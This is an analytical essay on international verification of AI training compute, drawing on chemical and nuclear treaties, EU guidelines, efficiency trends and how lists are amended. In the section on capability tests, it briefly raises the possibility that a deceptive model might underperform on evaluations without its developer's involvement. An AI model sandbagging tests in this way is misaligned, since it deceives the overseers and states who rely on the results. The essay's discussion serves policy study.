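$P$ is the number of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, and $D$ is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes. For each token, producing an output takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

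A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, would need

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.25 \times 10^{13}) = 3 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP},$$

the same as the 90-day run on 10,000 H100s. The developer must count a token each time the model processes it. One of the European Commission's examples is a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, which counts as about 10 trillion.

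The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token, but many recent models use only a fraction. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The smaller parameter count gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and the larger one gives $6 \times 10^{25}$. If a declaration form specified only "parameters", this model could therefore fall on either side of the EU threshold.

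#### From the chips

The second method starts from the hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U.$$

$N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the length of the run in seconds, $H$ the peak speed of one chip, and $U$ its average utilisation, the share of that peak it reaches. The Commission applies this formula to a model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s. At a peak of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, the result is about $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

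Utilisation is the least certain of the four quantities, particularly before the run. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A model reported at $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP might have used as much as $1.17 \times 10^{25}$. A treaty with the same margin could require a declaration whenever the upper end of the estimate passes the threshold, which would in effect lower a threshold of $10^{25}$ to about $7.7 \times 10^{24}$.

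An inspector who has both estimates can compare them. Suppose a developer declares 10,000 H100s for 90 days but describes a model that needed only $10^{25}$ FLOP. The chips would have averaged 13% of their 16-bit peak, which is low for a large training run. The developer should be able to explain the low figure, which may have an innocent cause such as long breakdowns or other work on the same chips.

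The two methods must also treat number formats consistently. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so $H$ has to match the format the developer used. The chip's TPP is the same in both formats, so a treaty that measured clusters by TPP and runs by FLOP would need a rule for converting one into the other.

### Sixteen chips, a week and two years

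The MIRI draft's cluster threshold of 16 H100s depends on such a conversion. With the 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation that the MIRI notes assume, each chip has an effective speed of about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. Sixteen of them together perform $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second. The time they need to reach the draft's reporting threshold for training runs is

$$\frac{10^{22}}{1.6 \times 10^{16}} = 6.25 \times 10^5\ \text{seconds} \approx 7.2\ \text{days},$$

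and the time to reach its ceiling is

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1.6 \times 10^{16}} = 6.25 \times 10^7\ \text{seconds} \approx 2\ \text{years}.$$

The notes call the second run "somewhat impractical", so the register of clusters supports the ceiling on runs.

The same calculation works for any pair of thresholds. Drafters choose the size of run they care about and the shortest time in which an unregistered cluster should be able to complete it. They then divide the size by the time and by the effective speed of a chip to get the largest cluster they can leave off the register. The table assumes $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for each H100.

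| Size of run | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 130 | 32 | 16 |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 1,300 | 320 | 160 |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 13,000 | 3,200 | 1,600 |

If states wanted to know only about runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP, registering clusters of 16 chips would be a waste of effort, since such a cluster would need almost 200 years to finish one. It would be worse to require declarations of runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP but register only clusters above 10,000 chips, because a cluster just below the limit could finish such a run in 12 days without appearing on any register. Negotiators who raised one threshold as a concession would have to recalculate the other.

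A single H100 can perform $10^{22}$ FLOP in 116 days, so no practical register could support a reporting threshold that low. The notes acknowledge that people could reach this threshold on undeclared chips. Reporting of runs on fewer than 16 chips therefore depends almost entirely on the developer's honesty.

The result also depends on the number format. At 16 bits and the same utilisation, the cluster would take about two weeks and four years. If states chose a cluster threshold on the assumption of 16-bit training, a move to 8 bits would halve the time without any additional chips.

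### What counts towards the total

Under the Commission's general rule, developers count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's abilities. The Commission gave examples of compute that counts and compute that doesn't, but it did not try to write a complete list because training methods change too quickly.

| Computation | Does the developer count it under the guidelines? |
|---|---|
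| Pre-training | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but the general rule covers it |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including samples the developer throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers | No |
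| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Abandoned runs | Not named; the answer depends on whether the developer reuses the weights |

#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Much of the compute goes into producing attempts, and the formula $6PD$ omits this compute if $D$ includes only the tokens used to adjust the model.

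Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on 1 trillion of them. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Training on the selected tokens takes $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. A developer who counted only training would leave out more than three-quarters of the compute.

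In the European Commission's example for synthetic data (data generated by a model), a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10. The same reasoning suggests counting both successful and failed attempts in reinforcement learning. The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train a scoring model, but they do not say whether to count the compute used to run it. Since reinforcement learning can take a large share of the total compute, a treaty should mention it explicitly and say whether running the scoring model counts.

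#### Synthetic data and distillation

The exclusion for public synthetic data exists because developers may be unable to tell such data from other text on the internet. However, it means two identical models could have different totals because one developer published its synthetic training data and the other kept it private. An agreement could keep the exclusion for public data generated by unrelated parties and require developers to count any data they generated themselves, published or not.

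The exclusion for distillation matters more. A developer that trains a small model with help from a large one counts the compute used to train the small model and to generate any private data for it with the large model, but not the compute used to train the large model. If training the large model took $10^{26}$ FLOP and everything else took $10^{24}$, the small model's total is $10^{24}$. Including the large model's training compute would put every model distilled from it above the threshold, even a very weak one. It would be simpler to leave the total alone and have the developer name the large model in its declaration.

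#### Fine-tuning another developer's model

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This test is indicative, and the Commission says few modifications currently meet it. Like the 30% rule for chemical mixtures, the test is based on a share, so the amount it allows grows with the original model's training compute. If the original took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, a company could use up to $10^{26}$ FLOP on modifications, ten times the EU threshold, without taking on those duties.

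If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the limit for a model above the EU threshold is a third of $10^{25}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. The company that has the original figure is therefore allowed a modification thirty times as large. The MIRI draft avoids this by setting a fixed limit for further training, whatever the size of the original.

A relative test can also mean that nobody has to report a model's total compute. Suppose one company trains a model with $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and another adds $2.4 \times 10^{24}$. The total is $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, but the first company counts only its own work, and the second has used less than a third of the original amount. A treaty could close this gap by requiring whoever trains a model last to declare the compute it inherited as well as what it added. Original developers would then have to publish their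 totals, or at least give them to anyone who receives the weights.

#### Abandoned runs

Suppose a developer plans a run of $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, stops halfway because the model has stopped improving, and trains a better design from scratch with $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The guidelines exclude compute that helps a model only through what people learnt from it, so the new model's total is probably $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If the developer instead continued from a saved copy of the failed model, the compute used to train that copy would also count.

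This makes sense for a law about models that companies sell, but an agreement between states would have other reasons to cover the failed run. The developer may still have the weights, and a model that disappointed its developer could still be dangerous. The run also occupied a cluster for weeks, and an inspector who compared the cluster's capacity with its declared work would find that time unexplained if the run went undeclared. States could list abandoned runs separately without adding them to any other model's total. Advance notice would also help, because the developer would have reported the planned $2 \times 10^{25}$ before anyone knew the run would fail.

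### What inspectors can measure and what they must look up

Chemical inspectors can examine the outside of reaction vessels and take samples to look for undeclared chemicals, but they depend on records to learn a plant's past output. At Schedule 2 sites they are entitled to see records, as appropriate, to check that production matches the declaration, according to the treaty text from the Federation of American Scientists. At Schedule 3 sites they see records only if they and the inspected state agree that it would help.

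For AI compute, the quantities in a cluster declaration are mostly physical and those in a training declaration are mostly not.

| Quantity | What an inspector can check physically | What depends on records |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Count them, read serial numbers, run test programs | Chips that left before the visit |
| Network | Trace cables and read the ratings of switches | How the operator connected the chips in the past |
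| Length of a run | Power and network activity, if meters were already in place | Dates of runs before the meters arrived |
| Utilisation | A rough estimate from power and heat | The exact figure |
| Parameters | Count them in a model file | Whether the file is the model that the developer trained |
| Training tokens | Nothing | Data and training logs |
| Synthetic data and abandoned runs | Nothing, apart from the power they used | Logs and staff accounts |

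*Article VII* combines both kinds of check. The agency could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators might also have to declare what their chips compute, and the agency could rerun some of that work at its own facility to see whether it gets the same result.

Rerunning is the strongest check on records, but it is slow. An agency with 1,000 H100s at 40% of their 16-bit peak would need more than two years to repeat a run of $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and about nine days to repeat 1% of it. The agency would have to choose short stretches at random to repeat, and the developer would have to save enough copies of the model for it to start from. A successful repeat shows that the declared work took place, but not that the operator declared everything. When no available method gives enough assurance, the draft article requires the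 operator to switch the chips off. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off much more easily than what it is computing.

The EU relies on records. A developer's notification to the European Commission gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the developer estimated it. The Commission's AI Office can demand more documents and fine companies for false or misleading answers. It made its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. They concerned safety, security and copyright, with no mention of training compute. If a company's answers are insufficient, the office can test the model itself, but a test measures the model's abilities and gives little indication of how many operations its training took.

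Physical checks can still set an upper limit on the computation a developer can claim. Inspectors who have confirmed that a site held 10,000 H100s for 90 days know, without the developer's logs, that those chips performed at most about $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations, even at 8-bit precision and full speed. Below that limit, they would need the logs to tell whether the site trained one model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, trained ten smaller ones, or spent the time answering customers' questions.

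## Whether training compute measures danger

Suppose inspectors could establish the size of every training run to the last operation. They would still not know how dangerous the resulting models were. Someone who rejects the chemical analogy for this reason could argue as follows:

1. Sorting items into tiers by danger requires a property that belongs to the item and stays fixed.
2. Toxicity is such a property.
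3. The danger of a given amount of training compute changes with training methods, data and later use.
4. Therefore, FLOP tiers cannot rank danger as the chemical schedules do.

The claim about training compute is largely right, and the evidence for it has grown since 2024. The claim that tiers must be based on a fixed property is weaker, because the Chemical Weapons Convention's tiers are not based on one either.

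### Fixed properties in the chemical regime

A chemical's toxicity hardly changes. Novichok agents were as poisonous before states added them to Schedule 1 as they were afterwards. Gas masks and antidotes can reduce the harm from an attack, but they don't make the agent less toxic.

The schedules rank chemicals by more than toxicity. Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2 because of what a chemist can make from it, and the fourth tier covers what a plant could produce, even if its current products are harmless. Quantity thresholds are also proxies for danger, since 30 tonnes of phosgene at a plastics factory is less worrying than one tonne in an army depot.

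These proxies work because their link to danger changes slowly. A plant with reactors of a given size will be able to make about as much nerve agent ten years from now as it can today. A tier therefore needs only a property whose link to danger holds until states can next revise the list. Whether training compute qualifies depends on how fast its link to danger weakens, and on how much danger varies between models trained with the same compute at the same time.

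### The debate in 2024

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of her evidence was that small models had overtaken large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

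Training compute also depends on the amount of data, though. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the formula $6PD$, the two runs took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ and $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The better model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, a much smaller gap than the parameter counts suggest, but a FLOP threshold between the two would still have covered only the weaker model.

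Hooker also doubted that anyone could choose the right threshold. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, predict fairly well how accurately a model will guess the next piece of text. They predict much less reliably when it will acquire a particular skill, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Neither the American order nor the EU's AI Act justified its threshold. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the order's lower threshold for biological models sixfold but seemed no more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid that lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training set.

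People drafting international agreements have not settled on a threshold either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them specify thresholds, and these four would ban training above limits ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute as a measure while conceding that it is a "very crude proxy for risk". They argue that more compute lowers a model's error, that lower error tends to bring more capability, and that more capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these correlations is loose, and the last also depends on matters outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack.

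Heim and Koessler argue that compute works better as a first check than the alternatives. A developer can estimate it before training, and outsiders can verify it without seeing the model's design. With a given training method, a developer can't cut compute without making the model worse. They recommend compute thresholds as an "initial filter". A developer that crossed one would have to give notice and test the model, and the results would help determine the safety measures. EU law similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks to society, although the number of users doesn't measure harm.

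The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hooker mainly objects to fixed thresholds and to using compute as the only measure of risk, and Heim and Koessler also want thresholds that change and are backed by tests. The remaining question is whether a compute filter would miss dangerous models. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and they recommended counting only pre-training compute because later training usually took about 1% as much. Events since then have counted against both of these views more than against the idea of a filter.

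### Better methods and better data

Researchers refer to improvements in training methods as gains in algorithmic efficiency. MIRI assumed for its draft that this efficiency triples every year, a rate taken from a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a higher figure. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI trends, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score $C$. They related the score to training compute $F$ by

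$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

Here $k$ measures how much a model gains from more compute when the training recipe stays the same, and $b$ rises as methods and data improve. They estimated $k$ at about 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of

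$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

This result partly supports compute thresholds, because with the same methods and data, a larger run predictably produces a better model. Ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score. But improvements in methods and data add the same amount in about sixteen months, so by then a run at one tier's threshold could match the score that originally took a run at a threshold ten times higher.

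The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had only four models in each family, and their central estimates ranged from 4 to 20 times a year across families. The method also assumes that better recipes help small and large runs equally.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an earlier model's capabilities. For each of several capability levels, the author fitted a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had each set a new low for the compute needed to reach that level. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. After considering other studies, the author expected about 20-fold. Catching up is easier than leading because followers can copy known methods and train on a leader's output.

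Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain per year for all training, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The last column of the table shows, for each rate, how much compute a run would need today to match a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP two years from now.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range | $10^{24}$ FLOP after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
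| 2024 study of pre-training | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | $9 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | $10^{26}$ |
| MIRI, for catching up | 20 | 2 to 200 | $4 \times 10^{26}$ |

At a factor of 20, by the time the agreement took effect, a training run at the MIRI draft's ceiling would match one close to the largest of 2025. That would be a serious problem for a ceiling meant to keep models well below the frontier. But it would not necessarily let anyone build the superintelligence that MIRI fears, because part of the catch-up rate comes from distillation, which needs a stronger model to learn from.

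Individual models also depart from the trend. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and achieved similar performance with about a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 probably also took less training compute than OpenAI's older GPT-4.5, yet it scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. With unchanged methods, a gain that large would take about 28 times the compute. Some of the gain comes from the extra computing that GPT-5 does while answering. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that the leading language models are the ones trained with the most compute, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued they had "consistently been" when GPT-4 was current.

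Some evidence supports thresholds, because certain methods help mainly in large runs. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared a modern transformer, the design behind most language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If the pattern continued up to $10^{23}$ FLOP, the advantage would exceed 20,000-fold, although that is far beyond the range of the experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also reports that some innovations did little good, or even harm, at small scale. A developer limited to small runs would then miss much of the benefit of better methods, and might not discover which ones work.

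### Reinforcement learning, distillation and inference

Heim and Koessler knew that work after pre-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they did not expect it to let a model skip several generations. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with about ten times the training compute.

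It is unclear how much compute reinforcement learning now takes, because companies publish too little for Epoch to estimate a trend. A rule that counted only pre-training would leave this compute out. The European Commission's broader rule includes it, but the total would still be hard to interpret, because an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more ability than one used for pre-training.

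Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and ability. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with only 3% of its training compute. Fine-tuning takes even less, typically under 1% of pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Developers can also build on parts of existing models, or enlarge a model that someone has already trained. In each case the new run looks small because someone else has already done much of the training.

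A user can also make a finished model more capable by spending more compute on inference, for example by having it attempt a problem many times and choosing the best answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord warns that this might let a model trained below a threshold perform like one trained above it. But Ord doubts that a model at GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference compute, although one set of test results kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase.

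The regimes compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) all set their thresholds by training compute, and none imposes a duty because of inference. Ord points out that if expected inference were added to the total, the threshold would depend on how people use the model, which its developer can't know during training. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would also cap processing speed, at $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. Such a cap could restrict inference on one large cluster, but not on many small ones running the same model.

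### Ranking models and filtering them

The argument against FLOP tiers therefore holds as an objection to using them to rank models by danger. A treaty that put runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP in one tier and runs above $10^{26}$ in a stricter one could easily place the more dangerous of two models in the looser tier. Its ranking would also change every year, unlike that of the chemical schedules, where sarin stays at the top.

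Compute can tolerate larger errors as a filter for who must report than as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that stays at a tenth of the largest known training run. If Grok 4 had set that threshold, GPT-5 would still have passed it with a fifth of Grok 4's compute. States could reasonably use FLOP to decide which developers must report, as they use tonnes to decide which chemical plants must, and rely on other evidence to decide how dangerous each model is.

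The comparison with chemical plants suggests setting the compute threshold lower than the largest training runs alone would justify. A model that the threshold misses may already be dangerous, while the owner of a plant missed by a chemical threshold still has to convert the equipment and produce a useful quantity of poison.

### Three remedies and what they would disclose

States could lower the thresholds, adjust them for efficiency, or add a second tier based on capability tests. The table shows two versions of the efficiency adjustment.

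| Remedy | What states would disclose | Does the developer know before training whether it applies? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower thresholds | Compute, dates and locations of many more runs | Yes |
| One efficiency factor for all developers | Compute and test scores of leading models | Yes |
| A separate efficiency factor for each run | Performance data, and probably details of methods and data | No |
| Capability tests | Results and test conditions, and probably access to the model | No |

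#### Lower thresholds

Suppose states wanted a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP to keep catching models of the same ability. With a sixfold improvement each year, after three years they would have to lower it to

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6^3} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Sixteen H100s could finish such a run in about a month, on the assumptions in the MIRI notes. MIRI estimates that a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP costs around a million dollars, so this one would cost roughly \$50,000. To cover such runs, states would have to collect declarations from universities and small companies as well as leading developers. Even if the threshold stayed where it is, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028.

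If it worked, the MIRI draft's ban on research into better methods would remove the need to lower the threshold. MIRI suggests that inspectors would probably enforce the ban by checking monitored runs against a list of methods that predate the agreement. Developers would therefore disclose their methods as well as the size of a run.

#### Thresholds adjusted for efficiency

The simplest adjustment divides the threshold by an agreed factor each year. Companies would know the new figure in advance, but states would have to agree on the factor, which would probably be contentious because the choice makes a large difference. After three years, a factor of 3 would lower a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP to about $3.7 \times 10^{23}$, while a factor of 20 would lower it to about $1.3 \times 10^{21}$, almost 300 times less.

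An international body could estimate the factor itself if states supplied compute figures and test scores for their leading models. It might use the method of Ho and colleagues, who also tested whether it could detect a sudden change in the pace of progress. In simulations with moderate noise, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed. States would therefore be unwise to let such a measure change a legal threshold without human review.

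A single factor for everyone would also treat efficient and inefficient developers alike. States could instead calculate each run's "effective compute", meaning the compute an older method would have needed to match its result. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this for now, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure performance and the calculation depends on results that come after training. Checking the calculation could also expose a company's progress in training methods, which a government might be more reluctant to reveal to a rival than the number of its chips.

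Hooker proposes a relative threshold, under which auditors would examine the 5% to 10% of each year's models that score highest on an index of several risk measures. Auditors could plan their workload, and nobody would need to estimate an efficiency factor. However, states would have to report far more models so that they could be ranked. If most models became dangerous, the threshold would leave most of the dangerous ones unexamined.

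#### A second tier based on capability tests

If states combined a compute threshold with tests, as Heim and Koessler suggest, a model that exceeded an agreed level of skill at, say, breaking into computer networks would move to a stricter tier. The test result would reflect improvements from data, distillation and reinforcement learning without anyone having to count them. It could also reflect gains from compute used at inference if states specified a generous amount for the test.

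As with a ban on a capability, governments could dispute the test results. Even small changes in the wording of a question can alter them, and a company could choose easy tests or make its model perform badly on purpose. Heim and Koessler point out that a deceptive model might also underperform without the company's involvement. A foreign government would therefore want to repeat the test, so it would need access to the model or a third party with access that it trusts.

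The results might be sensitive too, because a detailed report on a model's skill at cyberattacks would help a rival judge what the state could do with it. As a compromise, an international body could run the tests and tell other governments only the model's tier, much as quantity bands hide a chemical plant's exact output.

The more basic difficulty with capability tests is timing, which is why MIRI chose FLOP limits instead. Developers can test saved copies of a model during training, but not before it starts. That delay is probably acceptable for an agreement meant to keep governments informed, and a cautious compute threshold combined with capability tests looks like the best of these remedies. An agreement meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing would have to rely mainly on limits set before training. It would need low compute thresholds and some control over training methods,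 along with the disclosure that such control requires.

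## How the lists are amended, and how fast

If states set compute thresholds, they will have to revise them as training methods improve. The older regimes revise their lists at very different speeds. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention left its schedules unchanged for 23 years. Wassenaar members change some entries every year, but since 2022 they have failed to agree on several of the most important additions. An AI agreement would need an amendment procedure that can keep up with the technology and that governments will still accept.

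### Two procedures in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a slow procedure for amending the main text and a faster one for technical changes. In the slow procedure, at least a third of the members must support considering the proposal within 30 days of its circulation. The members then hold a special conference, where a majority of all members must vote for the amendment and none may vote against it. The amendment takes effect 30 days after every state that voted for it has ratified it. With 193 members, at least 97 governments would have to ratify, and a delay in any one of them could hold up the amendment for everyone.

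The faster procedure has six steps:

1. A member state sends its proposal to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW and circulates the text to all members.
2. The Director-General evaluates the proposal within 60 days of receiving it.
3. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days.
4. All members then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands.
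5. If any state objects, the conference of all members decides at its next session. It seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority.
6. The Director-General notifies members of the decision, and an approved change takes effect 180 days later unless they have chosen another period.

In practice the OPCW has counted the 60 days in step 2 and the 90 days in step 3 from the same date. An unopposed change therefore takes at most about 360 days, and most governments don't have to do anything, because not objecting counts as consent.

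Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states always use the faster amendment procedure to add a chemical to a schedule or remove one. They cannot use it to change the rules on challenge inspections. The tonnages that determine who must declare are in a separate annex from the schedules, and states may use the faster procedure to change them only if the change is purely "administrative or technical". A government that opposed lowering a tonnage could argue that the change was political and needed the slower procedure. An AI agreement could avoid this argument by stating which procedure applies to each of its thresholds.

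### The Novichok amendment

On 4 March 2018 a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent that was on none of the schedules. A second poisoning with the same agent that June, in nearby Amesbury, killed a woman. The OPCW's scientific advisers had considered rumours about such agents in 2011 but found no information they could verify, according to Kelle.

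Guatemala raised the idea of changing the schedules in early April 2018, and two weeks later Russia urged the Director-General to draft a change. But only a member state can make a formal proposal, and none did until six months later, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to Schedule 1.

| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | Three states submit their proposal | 0 |
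| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General evaluates it | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends adoption | 90 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts the change | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies members | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect | 600 |

The Council made its recommendation on the last permitted day. Russia dissociated itself from that decision without blocking it, then objected less than a week before the 90-day objection period ended. Sanders-Zakre, in *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*, quotes the Russian foreign ministry's complaint that the proposal was "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view". The ministry called one of the chemicals "theoretical". Britain's ambassador called the objection cynical.

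Russia had also proposed a package of five elements in November 2018. The Council voted it down in February 2019, largely because OPCW staff had concluded that one of the five did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Burundi objected to the rejection, and because one government's objection is enough to send a rejected proposal to the conference, the Russian proposal went there as well.

Russia held talks with the three other sponsors and submitted a modified version in September. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records its adoption, and Kelle writes that the conference passed both proposals together by consensus. Kimball reported in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that the Director-General said it was the first update to the chemical lists in the treaty's history.

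Without Russia's objection, the first proposal would have passed in mid-April 2019 and taken effect that October. The objection delayed the change by about eight months and gave Russia time to get chemicals it chose onto the list. But Russia could not have stopped the change alone, because two-thirds of the conference could have outvoted it. The case is an imperfect guide to how a state would behave if it openly wanted to keep an item off a list, because Russia denied any part in the poisoning and would have looked odd trying to keep the poison off the list.

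#### From a new entry to the first reports

Declarations took even longer. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set 2 October 2020 as the deadline for declaring 2021 plans involving the new chemicals. The first reports on past activities were due on 31 March 2021, more than 29 months after the original proposal, and covered only the period since 7 June 2020.

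The Convention also gave no deadline for declaring a laboratory that was already working with a chemical when it was added to the schedule. The normal rule for a new facility requires 180 days' notice before work begins, which was impossible for work already under way. OPCW staff decided that such laboratories could carry on as long as their governments declared them by 2 October. The same question would arise at every revision of an AI agreement, since a lower threshold would nearly always cover some training runs that had already started.

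National law also lagged behind the treaty. In January 2021, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) published the rule that added the chemicals to American regulations. Canada had co-sponsored the proposal, but the change did not take effect there until 5 February 2021, according to the Canadian edition of the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

The delay did limited harm, because the Convention's general ban already covered Novichok agents, but an AI agreement might have no such ban.

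### Revising the nuclear lists

The Nuclear Suppliers Group changes its lists by consensus, so any of its 48 members can block an amendment. A permanent body of technical experts looks for items to add or delete and for obsolete technical limits. It advises a consultative group, which meets between the annual plenary meetings where members make decisions. The Suppliers Group set up the expert body in 2013, at the end of a three-year review of both lists that produced 54 amendments, according to the IAEA.

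Most changes are small. In 2025 members amended the entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand. They lowered the entry's outlet temperature range to match how the machines operate, and added helium to the gases it covers.

Governments may apply an agreed change at different times. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines*, a page on its website, describes the annual update as preliminary. Every three years the group sends the accumulated changes to the IAEA for official publication, and each government chooses whether to act on the annual update or wait for that publication. According to the group, the IAEA published the decisions of 2023, 2024 and 2025 on 21 April 2026. A government that waited would have applied the July 2023 changes about 33 months after they were agreed.

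Two members can therefore use different versions of the list at the same time. This is a nuisance for an exporter who needs a licence in one country but not in another. In a declaration system, it would also create false alarms, because one state would report chip exports that its partner did not yet have to report as imports. An AI agreement should set a single date for each amendment to take effect in all member states.

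The annexes to the Additional Protocol, which list the nuclear activities and exports that states must declare, have a separate and much faster amendment procedure. The IAEA's Board of Governors can amend them on the advice of a working group of experts, and an amendment takes effect four months after the Board adopts it. The Board has 35 member states and can decide by vote, so no single state has a veto. States agree to this procedure when they accept the protocol, so they do not have to ratify each change.

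However, the Board seems never to have used the power, which is why Annex II has fallen behind the suppliers' trigger list. A short procedure helps little unless someone is required to start it, for example through a compulsory annual review.

### Wassenaar since 2022

All 42 Wassenaar members, including Russia, must agree to any change in the lists. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* attributes the failure of several proposed additions to a Russian veto. *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, by the law firm Akin, dates the start of the vetoes to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

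Members still agree on less contentious matters. At their plenary in December 2025, they updated entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lighting systems that no longer had military significance. The statement mentions no new entries for quantum computers or advanced chips. The next regular plenary is due in December 2026.

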